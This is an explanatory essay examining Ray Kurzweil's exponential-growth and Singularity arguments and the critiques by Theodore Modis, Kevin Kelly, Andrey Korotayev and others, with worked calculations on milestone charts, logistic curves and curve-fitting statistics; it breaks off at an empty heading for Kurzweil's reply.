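# Criticism of Ray Kurzweil's exponential trends by Theodore Modis, Jonathan Huebner and others

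## Kurzweil's argument and the curves it rests on

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, developed early systems for text recognition, speech recognition and musical synthesis, and now works on artificial intelligence at Google. He argues that technological change accelerates exponentially and will lead around 2045 to an upheaval he calls the Singularity. He supports the forecast with historical curves, some of which begin at the big bang. Several scientists dispute the curves, the conclusions he draws from them, or both.

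In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Mathematicians use the word for a point at which a quantity exceeds every finite limit. Kurzweil uses it as a metaphor, since the growth he predicts becomes enormous but stays finite. He expects computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, and people to merge with machines after that.

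Kurzweil bases the forecast on a general claim, the law of accelerating returns, which he had already set out in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argues that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next, and that technology continues biological evolution. He thinks most forecasters go wrong because they assume the current pace will continue. His best example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many expected the rest to take a century or more. At a constant pace it would have taken ten thousand years. With the pace doubling every year it would have taken a little over thirteen, and the Human Genome Project finished in 2003.

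### Three kinds of growth

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage in every equal period. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it is N₀ × 2^(t/T), which grows without limit. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years, 1,024 after ten and about a million after twenty.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate, and m the time at which the quantity reaches half its ceiling and grows fastest. An exponential curve that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years. A logistic curve with the same start and early doubling time, but a ceiling of 1,000, reaches 31 after five years, 506 after ten, 970 after fifteen and 999 after twenty. The difference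 at year five is too small to detect in noisy data, and much of the dispute over Kurzweil's trends is about which of the two curves the data follow.

Hyperbolic growth accelerates more sharply than either. Its simplest formula is C / (D − t), where D is a fixed date. If C and D are both 20, the quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 at year 10, 4 at year 15 and 8 at year 17.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and at year 20 the formula has no finite value.

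For computing, Kurzweil favours a curve he calls double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It lies between the exponential and the hyperbolic. Doubling times shrink, as they do in hyperbolic growth, but the quantity remains finite at every date.

Kurzweil draws nearly all his charts on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows calendar years, exponential growth appears as a straight line, double exponential growth bends upward, and a logistic curve starts straight and then flattens.

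### Milestones and measurements

Kurzweil offers two bodies of evidence, and they have different weaknesses.

Kurzweil's more sweeping curve is a chart of turning points in biological and technological history, showing how long ago each event happened and how much time passed before the next one. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil added two more plots to answer the suspicion that he had picked events to fit. The first used fifteen lists by other thinkers and reference works, and the second used 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis had drawn from such lists. Both also showed a roughly straight line.

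Both axes of these charts are logarithmic, however, so a straight line at about 45 degrees, as the charts show, means that the gaps between events shrink in proportion to their distance from the present. If events a billion years ago came 100 million years apart, events a million years ago came 100,000 years apart. This pattern, which Kurzweil calls exponential, is hyperbolic, with events crowding together without limit as the line approaches the present.

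Kurzweil's other evidence is the measured price-performance of information technology, meaning how much capability a fixed sum buys. The main plot shows 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century, rated by instructions per second per thousand inflation-adjusted dollars. The points rise and curve gently upward on a logarithmic vertical axis. Kurzweil reads them as showing that price-performance doubled every three years at the start of the century, every two years in the middle, and about every year by the time he wrote.

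The one-year doubling time depends on what one counts. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled every two years, and processor speed doubled every 1.8 years. When Kurzweil compared the computer he used as a student in 1967 with his 2004 notebook, he found about eight million times more processing per dollar, a doubling roughly every year and a half. He gets closer to one year by adding gains in memory, storage and software.

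Kurzweil found similar trends outside computer chips. The cost of sequencing DNA fell from about ten dollars per base pair in 1990 to a couple of cents in 2004. Magnetic disks also improved exponentially, even though their engineers worked at other companies and on a different physical problem. The breadth of these trends, and the lack of any industry road map for the machines of 1900, give him an answer to people who call Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) a self-fulfilling prophecy because chip makers plan to meet it.

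The price-performance of computers is much firmer evidence than the milestones, because it is based on recorded speeds and prices. Somebody has to judge what counts as a milestone, and no instrument can measure the importance of the Cambrian explosion against that of the printing press. It is still unclear how long the computing trend will last and whether computing can represent technology as a whole.

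### Why growth should feed on itself

Kurzweil attributes the acceleration to positive feedback. On the website Edge, he gave the example of computer design. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire, whereas later engineers specify a few high-level parameters and let software work out a dozen intermediate levels of design. Investment creates a second feedback loop, because a technology attracts more money as it becomes more useful, and the money speeds up its development further. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects, and by 2005 its yearly revenue exceeded a trillion dollars.

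Kurzweil turns this into equations in an appendix to the 2005 book. W stands for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V for the computing power that a unit of money buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, since better knowledge makes better machines, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since better machines speed up research. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, so W grows exponentially. If the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, W's growth becomes double exponential.

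Kurzweil also considers a stronger feedback, in which knowledge W grows as dW/dt = W^a with a greater than 1 and becomes infinite at a finite date. When a equals 2, the curve is a hyperbola. He rejects this model partly because infinite knowledge is hard to reconcile with finite matter and energy, and partly because the computing data fit a double exponential.

The result depends heavily on the exponent a. Kurzweil regards simple proportionality, with a equal to 1, as a conservative assumption, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. But if discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out, so that a falls below 1, knowledge still grows faster each year, yet more slowly than any exponential. With a at one half, it grows only as the square of time. The case for proportionality has to come from the historical record, since the algebra shows only what follows from assuming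 it.

### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil concedes that no single technology grows exponentially for ever, but he argues that exponential growth continues across a series of them. He calls a method of solving a problem a paradigm; shrinking transistors on a flat chip is one example. Each paradigm, he says, follows an S-curve: slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as its potential runs out. As a paradigm nears its limit, research money moves to possible successors, and one of them, often already used in some niche, takes over. Each new S-curve rises faster and higher than the last, and together they trace an exponential.

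Computing supplies his main example, with five paradigms in about a century:

1. electromechanical calculators
2. machines built from relays (electrically operated switches)
3. vacuum tubes
4. discrete transistors
5. integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law describes

The shift from vacuum tubes to transistors illustrates this process. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes through the 1950s until they could make them no smaller. By about 1960 transistors already had a solid market in portable radios, and computer makers adopted them. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to reach the end of their S-curve before 2020, and three-dimensional molecular computing to follow as the sixth paradigm. He accepts that computation has a final physical limit, but thinks the trend will not approach it until late this century.

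Kurzweil's argument is stronger than critics of naive extrapolation sometimes allow, because showing that flat silicon chips must eventually stop improving does not refute it. However, it generalizes from four past transitions between technologies. Demand and research money explain why people will look for a successor, but they do not guarantee that one exists or that it will be ready in time to keep the overall curve smooth.

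### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil separately claims that the general pace of innovation, which he calls the rate of paradigm shift, doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

The result depends on how one adds up the decades. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year and doubles every decade, it reaches 2 after ten years, 4 after twenty and 1,024 after a hundred. Counting each decade at its closing rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. That overstates the total, since the rate reaches its closing value only on the decade's last day. If the rate rises continuously, the total is the integral, (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years.

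| Years of progress, at the rate of 2000 | In 14 years | In 25 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its opening rate | 18 | 50 | 10,230 |
| Continuous doubling | 24 | 67 | 14,800 |
| Each decade at its closing rate | 36 | 100 | 20,460 |
| Kurzweil's figure | 20 | 100 | 20,000 |

Kurzweil evidently used closing rates for his longer spans. The Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of his 2005 talk, reports that he predicted 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100, which matches closing rates of 10,220 and 20,460. His fourteen-year figure fits no method exactly. He was also imprecise about the past. The book equates the whole twentieth century with about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, while in Edge's *The Singularity* he put it at twenty-five. These discrepancies do little to weaken the claim, because if the rate doubles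 every ten years, each century brings 1,024 times the progress of the one before, whichever method is used.

The doubling time is far more doubtful. In his notes, Kurzweil derives it from how long new communication technologies took to reach a quarter of the US population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web 7. Between the mobile phone and the Web, adoption times fell by 7.4 percent a year, which halves them in about nine years. Kurzweil treats a halving of adoption time as a doubling of the rate of progress. But over the 94 years from radio to the Web, adoption times fell by an average of only 1.6 percent a year, which halves them in a little over forty years. With that slower rate, the same integral yields roughly 250 years of progress for the century instead of 14,800.

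Kurzweil has a reason to prefer the recent figure, since the decline had steepened with each successive invention on his list. But using that figure makes the ten-year doubling depend on only two inventions, both ways of sending information. It is also unclear what a "year of progress" contains. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* raised this problem when it called the 20,000-year figure wildly wrong.

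### The argument in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both of his main dates: 2029 for a machine that passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human by text alone, and 2045 for the Singularity. He states the law of accelerating returns more modestly than in 2005, when he applied it to "any evolutionary process". He now argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. He still sets the law within a history of the universe in which each stage builds on the information processing of the last.

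The computing curve has changed more than the dates. Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. That equals about 13.5 doublings, or one every sixteen months. If price-performance had kept doubling every year, as he estimated in 2005, the gain over eighteen years would have been about 262,000-fold. The curve also no longer bends upward. He describes the new chart, which runs from 1939 to 2023, as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and told Science Friday that he had based most of his predictions on it. A straight line on that scale means simple exponential growth, without the second level of acceleration that he saw in the data in his 2005 book and derived in its appendix.

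The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* finds a faster-than-exponential trend up to 2023. It estimates that by 2030 computing would become about ten times cheaper if growth is exponential, and closer to a thousand times cheaper if the acceleration continues.

The best-known objections to Kurzweil's curves come from two physicists, Theodore Modis and Jonathan Huebner. Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil had used as evidence, replied that the data behind the curves are weak and that trends that look exponential are the early part of S-curves. Huebner went further in 2005, arguing that the rate of innovation, which he defined as important technological events per year divided by world population, had peaked in 1873 and had been falling since.

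## Modis's objections to the milestone chart

Theodore Modis collected the milestones for his own study and drew nearly the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), published three years before Kurzweil's book, he argued that the rate of change had peaked around 1990 and would now decline. He later complained that Kurzweil had both overrated and misread the data.

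### How Modis built the series

Modis began with twenty milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists that other people had drawn up, and ended with thirteen lists and 302 milestones. His sources included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, and chronologies from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied another list, and Modis compiled the thirteenth himself.

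To merge the lists, Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that widen geometrically towards the past, choosing the widths so that each bucket held one cluster. The peak of each cluster became one of 28 canonical milestones, which run from the big bang to a joint entry for the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995. This procedure favours a series with evenly shrinking gaps, because buckets that widen by a steady factor tend to yield dates spaced in the same way. But the procedure alone could not have created the pattern, because many buckets would have stayed empty if the lists had skipped long stretches of history.

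The series has much less data at its recent end than the total of 302 suggests. Seven of the thirteen lists record no event after prehistory except the present day, and one only dates fourteen human and pre-human species. Modis added his own list partly because the others covered the twentieth century poorly. The milestones at 50 and 5 years before 2000 come only from his list.

### From gaps to forecasts

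Modis wanted to estimate how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, which gives

change = importance / time to the next milestone

With the importance held constant, a gap half as long means twice as much change. The last five milestones work out as follows.

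| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Change (Renaissance = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 1.0 |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 2.6 |
| Modern physics, electricity, automobile | 100 | 50 | 6.3 |
| Nuclear energy, structure of DNA, transistor | 50 | 45 | 7.0 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown in 2002 | unknown in 2002 |

Change grows by a factor of about two and a half at each of the first two steps, and then by only 11 percent. Modis has no separate measure of complexity and gets these numbers by inverting the gaps between milestones. Kurzweil objected that mass extinctions reduce complexity even while the gaps keep shrinking. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis replied that the new species that follow an extinction leave the world more complex than before.

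Modis fitted two curves to the 27 values he could calculate. He plotted the values against each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date, because recent events are too close together to fit with an ordinary function of time. On the exponential curve, change grows by a factor of 2.13 at every milestone. His alternative, the bell-shaped curve of a logistic's growth rate, peaks just before the Internet milestone.

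Each curve gives values for the change that future milestones will bring, and the formula converts those values back into waiting times. The logistic fit puts the next milestone 38 years after the Internet, in 2033, and the one after that 45 years later, in 2078. (The text of the 2002 paper gives 2038 and 2083 because Modis counted from 2000; his later papers count from 1995.) The exponential fit puts milestones much closer together, and *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists its next five as 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021.

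Modis preferred the logistic curve, giving it a confidence level of 70 percent and the exponential 30 percent. A level of 30 percent is far too high to reject the exponential. Comparing the two curves directly gives stronger support for the logistic, which lowers chi-square, a standard measure of misfit, from 28.3 to 20.2 with one extra parameter. That would normally be good evidence for it, but chi-square depends on the error bars. The latest milestones had only one entry each, so Modis had no spread from which to calculate their errors and arbitrarily assigned them the average error. In 2006 he wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

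The two curves differ visibly at only one data point, the 45 years between the nuclear energy cluster and the Internet. On the exponential curve, that gap would be about 29 years. A small change would remove the discrepancy. If Modis had listed the personal computer as a milestone of 1977, the 45 years would have split into 27 and 18, close to the 29 and 13 on the exponential curve. The cluster containing nuclear energy, the structure of DNA, the transistor and the Second World War may also be more important than the others, since Modis's own rule gives a date shared by several events their combined importance. If the cluster had 1.6 times the standard importance, its point would lie on the exponential curve.

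Modis also tried his method on thirteen evolutionary transitions that Richard Coren had compiled. The logistic curve fitted very well, but its midpoint was around 1860 instead of 1990. Modis called the agreement both exceptionally good and fortuitous in the same passage. A midpoint in 1860 would mean that change had been slowing down throughout the twentieth century.

### Whether AI counts

Twenty years later, Modis returned to his forecasts with an argument from physics in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022). He defines entropy as a system's information content and complexity as its capacity to take in information at a given time, so complexity is the growth rate of entropy. If entropy follows an S-curve towards a ceiling, complexity must rise and then fall. For example, cream and coffee are easy to describe before they mix and after they have blended,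 and hardest to describe while they are mixing.

Modis concluded that complexity was now at its maximum. The exponential trend would have brought five milestones by then, but he saw none, so he kept 2033 and 2078 as the next dates. For 2033 he suggested a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and for 2078 teleportation or the creation of life. The coffee analogy gives little support to these dates, because it concerns a closed system, whereas Modis himself describes the world of the milestones as open. It also provides no way to tell how far the mixing has gone.

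*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, comparable to the Internet. It came ten years before the date predicted by the logistic curve and fourteen years after the first date predicted by the exponential. By Modis's formula, the 28 years between the Internet and AI imply about 1.6 times as much change as the 45-year gap before them. Change was therefore still rising in a period when his original curve showed it falling.

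Modis refitted the curve to fourteen milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire. The new curve peaks about three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2016, and moves the next milestone to 2050–2052. He considers the result largely compatible with the old one. But if the peak moves later when a new milestone arrives, it is hard to tell whether the rise has ended.

In practice, Modis decides which milestones count. He drew the 2025 data from Sagan, Boyer, a list he had made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones that he obtained from ChatGPT and edited. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and reports that two of them and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions. His treatment of social media shows the limits of such judgements. In 2012 he doubted a suggestion that Facebook belonged on the list, asking whether anyone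 would remember it in a thousand years, but in 2025 the AI milestone includes "social media". Someone who counted the smartphone (2007) and CRISPR gene editing (2012) as milestones could claim that the exponential forecasts for 2009 and 2015 had come roughly true.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) keeps AI as the fourteenth milestone and expects the next cluster around 2050. He now calls the method a "heuristic indicator", which is a fairer description because the decimal places in the fits suggest more precision than the method has.

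### How many lists were independent

In his 2006 review, Modis criticized Kurzweil for treating this material as stronger evidence than it was. Modis wrote that all the data behind the opening charts came from two of his own articles, and that he had failed to make the sources independent. Boyer had sent his list without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. Both lists relied heavily on the other twelve. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's calendar gave dates for the whole span, while the specialists' lists each covered a limited period and so gave that period extra weight.

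Modis objected most sharply to Kurzweil's count of fifteen lists. One of them, taken from Modis's second article, was simply the average of thirteen lists Kurzweil already had, so it added no new evidence.

Modis's own counts vary, however. He used thirteen lists in the 2002 analysis, mentioned fourteen in the 2006 review, and wrote in the 2012 chapter that twelve out of fifteen were independent. The numbers agree if the fourteenth list is Coren's, which appears in an appendix to the 2002 paper, and the fifteenth is the average. Removing the average, Modis's own list and Boyer's leaves twelve. But according to the 2002 appendix, Modis also assigned the precise dates for Sagan's list and the museum's. If independence requires that he had no part in the dating, at most ten lists qualify.

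Kurzweil argues that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". He says the lists differ in dates and criteria, which thickens the trend line without changing its direction. His chapter calls the lists "different", and Modis read too much into this when he accused Kurzweil of boasting that they were independent.

The defence holds up for the broad pattern. Without the average and Modis's two doubtful lists, the lists by geologists and biologists would still show few events in the first billions of years and many more later. The defence is much weaker for the last century, because the final two milestones come from Modis alone. Agreement among many compilers also does not rule out a bias that they all share.

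### What people remember

At the end of the 2012 chapter, under the heading "Playing the Devil's Advocate", Modis himself raised the objection that all the compilers lived at about the same time, and that fewer events stand out in collective memory the further back one looks. He wrote that this alone could account for the exponential pattern, so there might be no acceleration at all.

This could happen if important events occurred at a steady rate, but the chance of an event getting onto a list was inversely proportional to its age. An event 1,000 years ago would then have a tenth of the chance of one 100 years ago. The lists would contain as many events between 100 and 200 years ago as between 1,000 and 2,000, or between one million and two million. The gaps between listed events would grow in proportion to their age, which would produce the straight line in Kurzweil's charts.

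Memory is unlikely to explain the whole slope. Hardly anyone thinks that inventions on the scale of the steam engine came as often in the Stone Age as in the last three centuries. But we cannot tell from the lists how much of the slope is left after allowing for memory, because they record only what people chose to include.

Modis replied to his own objection in 2025. He argued that the most important milestones should not be forgotten over time, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten such an event. This addresses forgetting, but not the tendency to overrate events one has lived through. His original series has one milestone between 1500 and 1899 and three from 1900 to 2000, and a historian in 2500 might well merge some of those three.

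### A singularity at any date

In 2006, Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, raised a different objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" stops about thirty years before the present. Kevin Drum, a writer for the *Washington Monthly*, had extended the line to the present, which made it look as though the Singularity was already happening. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and found a singularity then.

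The chart's events pile up at the present, whatever the year, because its axis shows "years ago" on a logarithmic scale. The chart's 45-degree line has the equation log(gap) = log(k) + log(t), where t is the number of years before the present, so each gap is a fixed fraction k of t. If k is one half, events fall 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on. The gaps between them are 500, 250, 125 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1,000 years, so infinitely many events fit before the present.

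Franklin's graph would have looked much the same using Modis's dates, because moving the present from 2000 to 1800 takes only 200 years off each milestone's age. That changes the age of the milestone that includes writing by 4 percent, and the change is invisible for anything much older. The gap between the Renaissance and the industrial revolution rises from 59 to 93 percent of the time between the Renaissance and the present, which is a small shift on a chart that covers so many powers of ten.

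Kelly overstates the case when he writes that any graph on two logarithmic axes will show a singularity now. Events spaced a century apart would give a horizontal line. The gaps between events in the lists do shrink, even if the date on which they reach zero comes from how Kurzweil drew the chart.

Modis's exponential fit has the same problem. The future gaps between milestones start at 13.4 years and shrink by a factor of 2.13 each time, so they total only about 25 years. Every possible milestone would therefore have arrived by the early 2020s. Modis took this as a common-sense reason to prefer the logistic fit.

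Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that one may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic, and only if there are new paradigms to keep the trend going. He said it may be valid to extend his chart of how quickly people adopt new inventions, which is the basis of his ten-year doubling claim. He claimed only that the milestone charts show that paradigm shifts have accelerated.

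He also agreed with Kelly that exponential growth looks the same everywhere along the curve, and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. In his view, though, the effect on the world changes as growth continues. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. The doubling from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on a logarithmic plot but mattered far more.

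This is a reasonable answer to Drum, but the milestone charts then cannot support 2045 or any other date, and Kurzweil has to get the date from computing and other measured trends. The reply also weakens one of Modis's favourite arguments, that the expected milestones failed to appear between 2009 and 2021, because Kurzweil had already rejected the extrapolation behind them in 2006.

### Korotayev's re-analysis

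Andrey Korotayev, of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, did what Kurzweil had declined to do and worked out where the series leads. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed the milestones from the origin of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA. In the slides *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2022), he gives the result as

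milestones per year = 2.054 / x^1.003

where x is the number of years before 2029. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is plain hyperbolic growth, with each gap about half of the time left until 2029. Modis's last four known gaps come to 56, 49, 39 and 57 percent of that time, which is a fair match.

The fit's R² of 0.9989, where 1 would be perfect, is weak evidence for the singularity's date. The milestones span so many powers of ten that almost any line with the right slope has an R² close to 1. Replacing 2029 with 2045 would change the Renaissance's distance from the singularity by less than 3 percent, and the distances of older events by even less. The date depends on the last few milestones, most of which Modis chose himself.

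The hyperbola also predicted that the milestone after the Internet would come around 2012, halfway between 1995 and 2029. If Modis is right to count AI in 2023 and nothing before it, milestones are already arriving more slowly than the hyperbola predicts. This had to happen at some point, because real events cannot become infinitely frequent.

The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a comparable series of 20 "biospheric revolutions", compared with 27 in the Modis–Kurzweil list, according to a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Mathematical Models to Calculate the Acceleration of Innovation Across Time*. At least seven of Modis's turning points therefore have no separate counterpart in Panov's series. Panov later studied the slowing of scientific and technological growth. LePoire, another researcher in the field, suggests that change will continue without accelerating further, since half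 of the discoveries are still to come at the midpoint of a logistic curve.

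## Modis's argument that exponential curves turn into S-curves

Modis's other main argument, which does not depend on a list of milestones, is that exponential growth eventually levels off into an S-curve. In his 2006 review, he wrote that "Nothing in nature follows a pure exponential". He accused Kurzweil of extending straight lines, the mistake Kurzweil criticizes in others, but on logarithmic paper. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply freely until they run short of grass. Modis argues that epidemics, rumours and sales of new products follow the same law, because the number of new cases depends on both how many people they have already reached and how many they have not.

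The logistic equation expresses this law:

dX/dt = r × X × (1 − X/K)

Here X is the quantity, K its ceiling and r its initial growth rate. The last factor is close to 1 while X is small and falls to zero as X approaches K.

### How soon the curve bends

Modis calculated how long a logistic curve can be mistaken for an exponential. The logistic curve is X = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling and m is the midpoint. Long before m, it is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)). When X has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, e^(r(t − m)) equals p / (1 − p). The logistic is then at Kp and the exponential at Kp / (1 − p), so the exponential is higher by a fraction p / (1 − p) of the logistic's value.

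| Share of the ceiling reached | Excess of the exponential | Ceiling as a multiple of the current level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 33% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Modis takes an excess of 15 percent as the point at which nobody could confuse the two curves. (He describes these percentages as fractions of the ceiling, but they are fractions of the current level. At 13 percent of the ceiling, the gap is only about 2 percent of the ceiling.)

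The calculation is correct, but it gives only a minimum for future growth. If a trend shows no bend, it has probably reached less than 13 percent of its ceiling and can still grow at least 7.7-fold. It could just as well have reached only a millionth of its ceiling.

### Estimating a ceiling from the knee

To estimate the maximum a trend can reach, Modis uses the knee of the curve, the stage at which an exponential trend begins to look explosive. He points out that an exponential has no such stage, because it always grows by the same percentage and the apparent bend moves with the vertical scale. He instead defines the knee as the moment when growth starts to affect society seriously. He argues that this cannot happen below a tenth of the ceiling, and compares a process below that level to a tree seedling that rabbits can still eat. Modis concludes in *There Will Be No Singularity*, a 2011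 synopsis, that any trend now approaching its knee can grow only 7 to 10 times larger.

He supported the rule by estimating where the knee had fallen in three cases.

| Share of the ceiling at the knee | 2006 review | 2012 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 8% or 28% | 8% |
| Cumulative US oil production | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors on Intel processors | 3% | 12.5% |

The estimates vary because Modis has to judge when growth became explosive. For population he considered both 1950 and the seventeenth century as starting points. His transistor figures come from estimates rather than observations. He used Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's estimates of how many more generations of chips were possible, which were five in the first text and three in the second.

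Modis needed just as much judgement to apply the rule. In 2006 he placed the knee for supercomputers in 2045, when Kurzweil's trend would reach 6 × 10^23 operations per second. He concluded that computers would never reach 10^25, although his hundredfold limit would allow 6 × 10^25. Kurzweil expected 10^50 and beyond. For the milestone series, Modis placed the knee in the present.

The 10 percent minimum is the weakest step in Modis's argument. Banks and airlines already relied on computers in 1967, so by his rule computing had at most a tenfold improvement left. Yet Kurzweil's 2004 notebook delivered about eight million times more processing per dollar than the machine he had used in 1967. Modis could reply that new S-curves had replaced the 1967 curve, but then his rule would limit only a single paradigm, and Kurzweil already accepts that each paradigm has a limit.

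Modis also chose processes that people already knew or expected to level off, and even these did not all follow their S-curves. His oil curve stood at 7 percent of its ceiling in the early 1930s and about 20 percent in 1951, which puts its midpoint around 1973. By that curve, annual output should now be less than a fifth of its peak. Instead, after drillers learned to extract oil from shale, US output reached a record of more than 13 million barrels a day in 2024.

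Early data are a poor guide to a curve's ceiling, as Modis's own chapter shows. When Modis fitted a logistic to world population in the twentieth century, the curve levelled off at around 9 billion. When he fitted one to population since the time of Christ, in which the recent slowdown was invisible, the ceiling was 1,750 billion. A 1994 study of fitting errors by Modis and Alain Debecker gave an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way for such a case. Even the bottom of that range, about 440 billion, is nearly fifty times the other estimate.

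The method works better once growth has visibly slowed. Using data up to 1988, Modis predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of US deaths, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. By 1995 the share had leveled off near that figure. His curve had the epidemic's growth almost complete by 1994, so it was probably about half complete when he made the forecast, and nobody has shown that computing has reached the same point in its growth.

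### R squared and the American economy

Kurzweil printed R² values beside his exponential fits as evidence of their quality. Modis objected that a steep straight line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly, although each is a very poor fit to the other. The example is somewhat unfair, because a least-squares fit would not choose a line with the wrong slope. But a high R² is still weak evidence for an exponential. If an economy's growth slows steadily from 4 percent a year to 2 percent, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the economy's size still has an R² of 0.993.

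Modis preferred chi-square, which divides each gap between the curve and the data by its expected error, then squares the results and adds them up. For US gross domestic product (GDP) after inflation, he got 3,250 for the exponential and 1,112 for the logistic. The logistic can never fit worse, because it has an extra parameter, the ceiling, and turns into an exponential when the ceiling is high enough. But if the expected errors are right, an improvement of more than 2,000 is far too large to be a chance effect of adding one parameter.

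They are probably not right. The official annual series starts in 1929, so Modis had about eighty values, and a good fit would give a chi-square of around eighty. The logistic's was 1,112, so either it is also a poor description or he set the errors too small. Recessions and wars also push GDP away from its trend for several years at a time, whereas the chi-square test assumes that each year's deviation is independent. His comparison is good evidence that growth had not kept to one constant rate, but much weaker evidence for his conclusion that GDP had almost reached the midpoint of an S-curve and would grow more slowly from 2013.

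### Whether the envelope has a ceiling

Kurzweil's main defence is that a new paradigm takes over when an old one levels off. Modis answers that the successive S-curves together trace a larger S-curve, the envelope curve. He cites the stable chemical elements, which were discovered in four waves over three centuries, and Italian railways, which spread in three waves. He adds that growth slows between waves, which would interrupt Kurzweil's smooth exponential.

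In Modis's model, the component curves last longest around the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards its end. He therefore proposes using their durations to find the ceiling without measuring the envelope. For example, a worker who loads boxes of computers onto trucks and notices that product names change three times as often as they used to can conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted.

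Modis applied this to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor appeared, Vista had lasted 57 percent as long, and Windows 7 would last 53 percent as long if Windows 8 came out in 2012. He concluded that Windows technology would then be between 69 and 80 percent exhausted, and would reach its end in the late 2020s. But Microsoft released Windows 10 in 2015 and Windows 11 in 2021, about six years apart, which is longer than XP lasted. Release dates depend on business decisions as well as on how much a technology can still improve.

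His two historical examples also had obvious limits, namely the number of stable elements and the size of Italy. Modis is almost certainly right that computing's envelope has a ceiling, since nothing physical can grow forever. But his argument gives no reason to think that the ceiling is close.

Kurzweil had already addressed this in chapter nine of his 2005 book, where he estimated that an ideally organized one-kilogram computer could perform about 10^42 calculations per second, 10^16 times the capacity of all biological brains today. His estimate for all the matter and energy in the solar system was at least 10^70 calculations per second. These physical limits allow for enormous growth, but cost, heat or lack of demand could stop the trend far earlier. Modis expected lack of demand to stop it, and compared faster computers with faster cars, which he said people no longer want.

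### Kurzweil's reply

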